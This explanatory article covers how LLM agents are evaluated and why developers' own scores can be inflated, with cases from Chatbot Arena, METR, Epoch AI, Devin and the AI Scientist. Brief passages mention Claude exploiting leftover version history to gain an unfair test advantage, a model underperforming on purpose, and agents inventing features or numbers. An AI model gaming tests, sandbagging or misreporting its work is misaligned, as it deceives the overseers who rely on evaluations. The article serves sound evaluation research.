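# Independent Expert Evaluation of LLM Agents and Developers' Assessments of Their Own Systems

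## What an agent evaluation measures and who carries it out

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Agents write software, handle customers' requests, and search the web to compile reports. An evaluation tests how well an agent does such work. The first results usually come from the developer, who built the agent or its underlying model and has a stake in how others judge it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, CEO of Humane Intelligence, as saying that companies typically "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Third-party evaluators, who test systems they did not build and do not sell, can check the developer's results. The value of their check depends on what the test measures,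 what the testers know and what the developer lets them see.

No precise boundary separates agents from other systems. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree: a system is more agentic the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model itself directs the work. Counting agents still requires a cutoff. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required among other things that a system could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions.

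### Why an agent is harder to judge than a quiz answer

An agent evaluation measures a model together with its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions (many sources say "harness"). The scaffold affects the score because it determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see at step 200, whether a failed command is retried, and when the attempt ends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers routinely present as meaningful advances in models.

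*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that scaffold choice alone changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. The study was a controlled comparison on GAIA, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) for general-purpose assistants. Before running it, Starace registered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The results contradicted this: on the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

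Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between different scaffolds on which models are better. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but that entire interval is below the one for CORE-Bench Hard.

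An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same model and scaffold. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs for each of six combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark. Scores from single runs, which papers and leaderboards normally report, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Small tests are less reliable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers three models under four scaffolds on only 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold lowered one model's score by up to four tasks. But rerunning one combination unchanged gave 13 passes instead of 11, so with so few tasks, some of the apparent scaffold effect may be chance.

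The work being evaluated seldom has a single right answer. Evaluators can at least run tests on a codebase, but research reports are harder to assess. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives three reasons: experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, the correct answer changes as the underlying sources change, and long outputs leave more room for mistakes. A report can also look finished, with headings, citations and a firm conclusion, even though the source cited for that conclusion does not support it. In a simpler example from the guide, an agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

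### From a task to a published number

An evaluation consists of a task, a scaffold, a run, a transcript, an output, a grader, an aggregate score and a published claim, in that order, and it can go wrong at any of these points.

A task consists of an instruction and the conditions for success. It is unfair when the grader checks something the instruction leaves out. If a task asks for a script without naming a location and the tests look in one folder, a competent agent can fail. Anthropic's proposed standard is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

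A scaffold can prevent a capable model from completing a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier steps to keep the relevant facts in view. Allowing too few resources for a run (a single attempt at the task) can also hide an ability. In a UK AI Security Institute test that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Other flaws in a run can overstate an agent's ability. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by previous attempts.

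Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results. The transcript is a safeguard only if someone reads it, and for the longest tasks it can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*). The output is what the agent produces or changes, such as a file, a report or a database. An evaluator who mistakes the agent's closing message for the output will score the wrong thing.

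The grader, which can be a test program, a person or another language model, turns an output into a score. A language model in this role is called a model grader, and it usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Graders make mistakes, sometimes large ones. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, until an Anthropic researcher noticed, among other faults, that the grading program rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Because both changes were made together, the two scores don't show how much of the increase was due to the grader.

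Evaluators therefore need to check a grader against ground truth, such as a verified answer or an agreed expert judgement. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators who use a model grader to compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

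The aggregate score combines many results into one number, and the choice of formula can change that number considerably. An agent that passes a task three times out of four has a 98% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but a 42% chance of passing all three (pass^3). A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care about pass@3, while a company whose agent deals with customers should care about pass^3.

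The last part of an evaluation is the published claim, which puts the score into words and often says more than the score supports. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its publisher says it measures. The network's guide separates construct validity (whether the test captures the intended ability at all) from external validity (whether the result carries over from test conditions to real use). A benchmark's name can also mislead. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long tasks, for grading by expert reviewers, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that its results commonly reach the public through GDPval-AA, a version graded by a model. A reader who sees "GDPval" in a headline can't tell from the name whether experts or a model graded the results.

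### Who does the testing

In the simplest arrangement, the developer tests its own system alone. It has complete access to the system, can repeat a test as often as it can pay for, and decides which results to publish. The resulting scores can be too high without anyone intending it.

A developer can also hire outside experts to contribute to a study that it designs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. They rated how useful its guidance was, and OpenAI included the exercise in its assessment. In another case the company asked outsiders to review its methods and evidence instead of repeating the experiments, which needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. It adopted some of their recommendations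 and gave reasons for declining others. The experts contributed real knowledge in both cases, but OpenAI decided what to study and wrote up the results.

Third parties can test a system through public access. They need no contract with the developer and no approval of what they write. But like any customer, they can use only the released product, with its safeguards on and, often, its reasoning hidden. Probing a system hard may also violate the developer's standard terms of service, so Kapoor and colleagues want developers to offer evaluators legal protection.

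Under the last arrangement, the developer gives a third party privileged access. This can include early versions before release, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI has given the outside testing organisations METR and Apollo Research access to reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5. Such access lets evaluators find things that customers could not, such as a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI also sets conditions that affect how independent an evaluator can be. Its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications. It offers all of them compensation, which some decline and which never depends on the result.

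Little outside testing of agents is publicly documented. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents available at the end of 2025 and found documented third-party testing for three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. They found no information about such testing for 23. Only nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks, so most had no developer's score to check. The index relies on public documents, and few companies sent substantive corrections, so some of the missing tests may exist unpublished. Its entries on outside testing also concern safety more than everyday usefulness. The findings are nonetheless consistent with Brundage's (2026) broader judgement that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or the food supply.

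Independence and expertise are separate qualities in an evaluator. A virologist employed by the developer may understand the subject better than anyone outside the company and still have a stake in the answer. A university group with no ties to the developer may be scoring legal memos without a lawyer's help. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, treats the two qualities separately. It calls for every team that evaluates a model for serious risks, internal or external, to combine technical skill with knowledge of the field, and it suggests markers such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the area. It also calls for developers to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to their own tests, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for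 cases where a search finds nobody suitable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), written for an industry body of large AI developers, likewise lists independence of method and added expertise as different benefits of outside assessment. A buyer may need only one of them. A careful outsider without subject knowledge can check whether a company did its arithmetic honestly, but judging the quality of a toxicology report requires knowledge of toxicology, however independent the evaluator is.

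### A claim of 92%

Suppose a small team announces that its research agent writes acceptable reports 92% of the time, as scored by a model grader. The agent takes a question, searches the web and returns several pages with sources. The team built the agent, picked the questions, wrote the rubric and chose the grader. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry (ISED), sensibly recommends publishing such a figure with at least enough detail for readers to judge the evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for others to repeat it.

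"Acceptable" could mean that a report is on topic and has citations, or that a specialist would act on it without redoing the work. The same reports could score very differently under these two rubrics, so a reader would want to know which one was used.

A score is also less certain when it is based on fewer questions. If 92% stands for 23 reports out of 25, a standard 95% interval runs from about 75% to 98%. For 460 out of 500, it runs from about 89% to 94%. These intervals account only for chance and assume that the questions resemble the ones users will ask. If the team adjusted its prompts using the same questions it later reported results on, the score reflects how well the agent does on material it was tuned to.

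The reader needs to know how many attempts the agent had at each report. An agent that produces an acceptable report on 57% of first tries will reach 92% if the team counts the best of three, assuming that the tries are independent. Under the same assumption, an agent that succeeds on 92% of single tries has only a 43% chance of producing ten acceptable reports out of ten. The reader also needs the model version, the scaffold and the budget per report, since a customer who runs the agent more cheaply is using a different system from the one that was evaluated. Someone should also have read the transcripts and checked a few citations against their sources.

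The reader most needs to know how the model grader's verdicts compare with those of subject experts. A grader that passes every acceptable report and six in ten of the unacceptable ones would give a 92% pass rate to an agent whose reports are acceptable only 80% of the time. A flawless grader would give the same pass rate to an agent whose reports are acceptable 92% of the time, and only expert verdicts on the same reports can distinguish the two cases.

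## How a developer's own score can come out too high

The research agent's 92% score could mislead a buyer even if the grader made no mistakes, because the team chose the questions, decided when to stop improving the agent and picked which run to report. Each of those choices can raise the score without making the agent more useful to customers, even when the team is honest.

### Tasks, retries, baselines and demonstrations

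A success rate can come out too high when the team measures it on the tasks it used while building the agent, which are the obvious ones to choose. Suppose the team works through 50 questions, fixing whatever goes wrong until the agent can handle 46 of them. The resulting 92% reflects fixes made for those questions and is a poor guide to how the agent will do on new ones.

A task can also favor a system even if nobody tuned the system on it. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a controlled trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, had programmers write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) put the speed-up at 56% but object that the server was very basic, unlike most software work, and probably similar to a lot of code in the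 model's training data.

Extra attempts can raise an agent's score and are easy to miss in a comparison. Suppose two identical agents each succeed on 60% of single tries, but one gets a second try whenever the test program reports a failure. That agent will score 84%, assuming the tries are independent, and appear to lead by 24 points. Customers seldom have a test program to tell them that the first try failed, so the second may be worth little to them. Bigger budgets have a similar effect. If a developer gives its own agent ten times as many tokens as a rival's, the difference in their scores will partly reflect the budget.

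A comparison also depends on how much effort the developer put into the other system. It may have spent much more time on the prompts and tools for its own. If it runs a competing model in a basic scaffold and its own agent in a carefully tuned one, it could report a lead as large as the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two SWE-bench Pro scores, even if the models are equally good.

Demonstrations carry the least information. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten recordings, and the developer can publish a successful recording unedited. Viewers then know that the agent can complete the task, but they can't tell how often it does unless the developer also publishes the number of attempts.

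### Tuning on the test and choosing the best variant

Developers usually revise their first scaffold. They reword a prompt or add a tool, rerun the test, and keep the change if the score goes up. Some changes help, but others only coincide with a lucky run. Because the team keeps those and drops the changes that coincide with unlucky runs, the score can rise even if the agent doesn't get better. Teams usually guard against this by tuning on one set of tasks and then reporting a single run on another set they haven't looked at. This protection weakens if the team sees the second score, goes back to tuning, and tests on the same set again.

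Choosing among finished variants inflates a score in the same way, and here the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a developer has ten variants of an agent, each with a true success rate of 60%, and runs each on 100 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best of the ten variants will therefore score about 60 + 1.54 × 4.9 = 67.5%. The developer tested every variant fairly and reports the winner's actual score, but that score is 7.5 points too high, because every variant, including the winner, would average 60% on 100 new tasks.

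With two variants the expected best score is 62.8%, and with 27 it is 69.8%. Using more tasks greatly reduces this inflation. If each of the ten variants runs on 1,000 tasks, the expected best score is about 62.4%. The calculation assumes that luck affects each variant separately. If all ten run on the same tasks and mostly fail the same ones, their scores move together, and picking the best one raises the score less.

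Real variants also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score tends to be better than average. If the ten true rates varied around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring variant would score about 68.8% and have a true rate of about 62.4%. The developer would be right to release that variant, but advertising 68.8% would overstate its true rate by about 6.4 points.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

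On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chat models, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants in private and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the period before it released Llama 4.

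How much a company gains this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 rating points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, which can't both describe the same set-up. Their experiment on the live leaderboard is easier to interpret. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

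LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, published a rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depended on a variance the critics had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote on the released model. A model rated 11 points above another wins just under 52% of their contests, compared with about 64% for a 100-point lead. LMArena also said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the two copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error.

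The overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because selecting the highest score turns ordinary noise into a lead. The argument about fresh votes is better, because a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes after a release will correct itself, whereas a benchmark score in a launch announcement stays as it is. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard (they disclose this), and LMArena was defending its own product.

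LMArena did change its rules on pre-release testing. Under a policy dated May 2025, it marked a score as "provisional" if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release, and removed the mark after 2,000 new votes. By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, was marking any score from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. Companies may still test several variants in private, and Arena shares the results of unreleased ones only with the company concerned. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, but the 2026 policy includes neither measure.

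Llama 4 also had a simpler problem, because Meta's entry on the leaderboard differed from the model it released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, Arena now requires the company to confirm in writing that the released version is identical.

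Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on the leaderboard's data. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set resembling the Arena's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions scored by a model grader, so the result does not establish a similar gain among human voters. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that training can raise one score far more than general ability.

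### Commercial incentive

Commercial incentives can also inflate a developer's score indirectly, by affecting which results the company publishes and how long its staff look for mistakes. Singh and colleagues connect the pressure on leaderboards to the money and public attention now going into AI. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

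The pressure can raise scores even through legitimate repairs. The grading faults that an Anthropic researcher found in CORE-Bench, for instance, were real and had lowered Claude's score. A grader that passes wrong answers raises the score instead, and a company with a launch date has much less reason to investigate it. If staff look for faults only after disappointing results, the published scores will drift upwards even if every correction is right.

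### How well people judge the help they get from AI

People with nothing to sell can also misjudge these systems. METR, an outside testing organisation, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. Becker and colleagues paid them $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

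The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The trial was small, and its participants were working on large, mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues said that the slowdown might not hold elsewhere or with later models. The lasting lesson is that the programmers' own estimates differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points.

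METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. This selection lowered the measured time savings, because the cases most favourable to AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task.

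An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives that explanation some support. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thought AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it based this mainly on conversations with participants.

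Self-reported gains have meanwhile become much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. Speed can increase more than value because people use agents for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that is nice to have but hardly matters to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

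Programmers can also be right that coding agents make them faster, even if their company ships little more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that the agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. Reviewing the code took longer, and more of it needed revision.

Counts of output can also overstate a developer's gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have at least doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even on Kwa's favourable assumptions, the eightfold rise in code does not show that research output rose eightfold.

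METR has since tried a design in which participants can't choose their tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the pilot measures progress between two models and can't be compared directly with the 2025 result. The 2025 result can't be applied to today's agents, but METR's later trials have not produced a reliable figure to replace it.

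### What developers know about their own systems

Despite these problems, developers know things about their systems that an outsider can't learn quickly. They have watched the agent fail many times and know which tools break and which instructions it misreads. They can test it before release, before a fault has hurt anybody. They are also best placed to make it perform well, and an outsider who sets it up badly will publish a score that is too low. In METR's 2025 trial, only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, and Becker and colleagues acknowledged that better prompting or a better scaffold might have produced a speed-up.

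Private testing of variants has a similar defence. LMArena argued that it is good to help companies find their best models, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for the practice. But the advertised score is inflated when a company uses the same score to choose a variant and then to advertise it. Testing the chosen variant again on new tasks would let the company find its best model without advertising an inflated score.

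Outside evaluators often depend on information from developers. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed its ability to do AI research, relying primarily on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Two months later, METR (2026) based its main conclusion about Mythos 5.2 on a test of AI research skill, another questionnaire, and another interview. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text. Such assessments add independent judgement, but errors in the developer's benchmark scores could carry over into them.

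### A developer's benchmark with safeguards

A developer can also take precautions in its own tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, evaluated Brain Researcher, a scaffold they built for analysing brain scans. It gives a model a catalogue of neuroimaging tools, a database that links methods to published evidence, and rules about which analyses are acceptable. Seven models attempted 60 tasks with and without the scaffold. Their first choice of tool was correct on 93.6% of tasks with the scaffold, up from 23.3% without it, and every model improved.

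A gain that large could arise because the team wrote the answers to match its own catalogue. Chen and colleagues fixed the correct route for each task before running either condition, working with a co-author who does not develop the system. Three model graders scored the responses without being told which condition each came from, and gave credit for any method with the required capabilities, whether or not it used Brain Researcher's own tools.

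A second test used 50 questions to measure how often the models backed their claims with evidence that a grader could find and judge supportive. The rate rose from 4.6% to 22.0%, so most of the evidence still failed, as the paper states. People then checked 272 scored results, a fifth of the total, and agreed with 96% of the graders' verdicts. Where they disagreed, the graders had been too strict.

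Chen and colleagues identify some remaining circularity. The answers may share vocabulary with Brain Researcher's catalogue, which would favour models with access to it. Human agreement with the graders can't rule this out, because a grader may apply a biased answer key perfectly. The co-author who helped with the key did not build the software but still had a stake in the paper. The three models that graded the evidence were also among the seven under test, so they may have favoured their own work. That is a bigger concern for comparisons between models than for the effect of Brain Researcher, since the same seven models worked in both conditions.

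The baseline also lacked the catalogue, the database and the rules, so the main comparison doesn't show which of them helped. In a further test without direct queries to the database, the models still chose an acceptable route in 362 of 420 attempts (86.2%), which suggests that the database accounts for only a small part of the gain. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much running time or researchers' effort the improvement required.

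Brain Researcher's automatic review missed an error in a study of schizophrenia. Because of a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over part of the analysis. The hypothesis predicted a difference in one direction, but the agent counted statistically significant differences in either direction as support. Almost all the comparisons appeared to support the hypothesis until a human reviewer inspected the code and results. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported it.

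## What outsiders found when they checked developers' claims

Developers can inflate a score in many ways, but most may not do so. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of leading models, has done the closest thing to a systematic check, and its results were favourable to the developers.

### Scores that Epoch AI could reproduce

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates get 65% of them right and skilled non-experts 34%, even with access to the web. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own measurements for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. OpenAI had published 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. DeepSeek had published 71.5% for R1, and Epoch measured 71.7%. The widest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none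 of the eight differences was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is probably rare.

A comparison like this can miss small exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors ran from 2 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could detect only differences of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. Developers published seven of the eight scores, and Epoch took the eighth from a third party because Mistral hadn't published one. Six of the developers' seven scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. Chance or slightly favorable settings could explain a gap that small, and few buyers would care about it.

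Llama 4's GPQA score was within Epoch's margin of error, but its record on Chatbot Arena was worse. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" benchmark results. An accurate score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a company's other scores.

GPQA is also unusually easy to check, because each question has one right answer and anyone can rerun the test cheaply. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes testing libraries that word the same questions differently and use different default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). These differences may explain a larger discrepancy, which the eight-model comparison left out because it covered only one model per company. Anthropic claimed 65% for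 the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's measurements averaged 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't publish them.

### One model name, several systems

The best-known discrepancy concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024. OpenAI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch had built with OpenAI's funding. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that existing models scored below 2%, while o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran the test itself and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

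Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or let the model compute for longer on each problem. The problem set had also changed, from 180 problems in the version OpenAI used to 290 in Epoch's. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these causes. But OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%. If that score came from the same model and problems with less computation, then computation alone could explain the whole 15-point gap.

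The released model was also different from the December preview. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for cost and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate set of reasoning puzzles, found the released o3 significantly weaker than the preview, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports. So the 25% may well have been accurate, but it described a system that customers couldn't buy. Chen did mention the computing settings, but many people remembered only the percentage.

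AI models have become much better at mathematics since then, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But it can still be hard to know which system a score describes. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave it 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer ARC Prize benchmark. This time an outsider measured the scaffold's effect. In the ARC Prize Foundation's own test, Astra scored 99.9% in a particularly powerful scaffold, which confirmed OpenAI's claim, but about 37 points lower, at 63%, in the benchmark's standard scaffold. That was still well ahead of every other public model.

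Forlini also compared archived copies of the Astra post and found that several figures had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's rival model, Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. Some other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few points with the model version, scaffold and run, and that the changes were fixes to give its best estimates. A note on the post explained that OpenAI had reported the highest score at any effort level. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the accompanying technical document didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Outsiders need that number to tell whether a move from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

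### Devin on other people's work

Claims about a whole agent system are harder to check, because they are usually about work in general and the outsider has to decide what work to try. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. It reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, about three times the previous best. It also released a video of Devin completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork.

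In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe how their team at the research company Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks of their own. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and three results were inconclusive. It did well at moving data from Notion into Google Sheets, which took it an hour but needed only minutes of anyone's attention. It failed all five tasks that involved changing an existing project. When someone asked it to do something the hosting service Railway doesn't support, it spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. The team couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, so they couldn't give Devin only the ones it was good at.

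The trial is consistent with Cognition's benchmark score of 13.86%, which implies that Devin would fail about six times out of seven. Three successes out of 20 is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%. But the trial contradicted the description of Devin as an autonomous engineer and the impression left by the video.

The trial was still small, and the people who ran it chose the tasks and judged the results themselves. Three of the five failures on existing projects involved nbdev, an uncommon tool for writing software in notebooks, so a team using more common tools might have had better results. A second trial had similar results, however. *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer's account of ten tasks at the company Liquid AI, reports one full success and one partial success, at a total cost of $212. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer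 compared Devin to three to five interns and thought it worth $500 a month, but found that it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. A low success rate can be tolerable if failures waste little time or money and someone is available to finish the work.

These results describe Devin in 2024 and early 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 later solved about half of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks than the one Cognition used. Amplifying (2026), a tracker of coding agents, counted 161,000 public code changes that Devin proposed. The count shows that people use Devin, but not how many of the changes they accepted.

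### The AI Scientist

In 2024 Sakana, a Tokyo start-up, announced the AI Scientist, an agent meant to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper, for about $15 a paper. Sakana said it could also review papers with "near-human accuracy". In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it on one topic, how to make recommender systems use less energy.

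The outside evaluators first had to give the system working experiment code and two seed ideas, to which it added ten. Because it judged novelty by keyword search, it labelled all twelve ideas as novel, although several were established techniques. Five of the twelve experiments failed with coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment should have compared several settings of a new method for validating models, but it used the same setting throughout and never reran the standard method. The new method then appeared more accurate than the standard one, which is impossible by design.

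Beel and colleagues found Sakana's claimed cost of $15 per paper realistic. Their seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, but Sakana's own experiments were more complex. Beel's team also spent about 25 hours on the work, not counting installation, or roughly three and a half hours per paper. They thought reputable conferences would probably reject all seven papers, so the $15 figure covers a draft and doesn't show what a publishable paper would cost.

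The automated reviewer also rejected all seven papers, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because it rejected nine out of ten papers by people as well. Human reviewers had turned down the only one it accepted. Ten papers are too few to establish an error rate, but enough to make "near-human accuracy" doubtful. The rest of the evaluation was also narrow, with one dataset and one underlying model, GPT-4o.

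Sakana has since rebuilt the system. The first version went through four stages in a fixed order, while the second uses a tree search to explore several lines of experiment and pursue the promising ones. Sakana reported in 2025 that one of three papers from the second version scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares both versions with other research agents, but its reviewers were models, so it can't show whether human experts would find the papers better.

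### Who discovered the enzyme system

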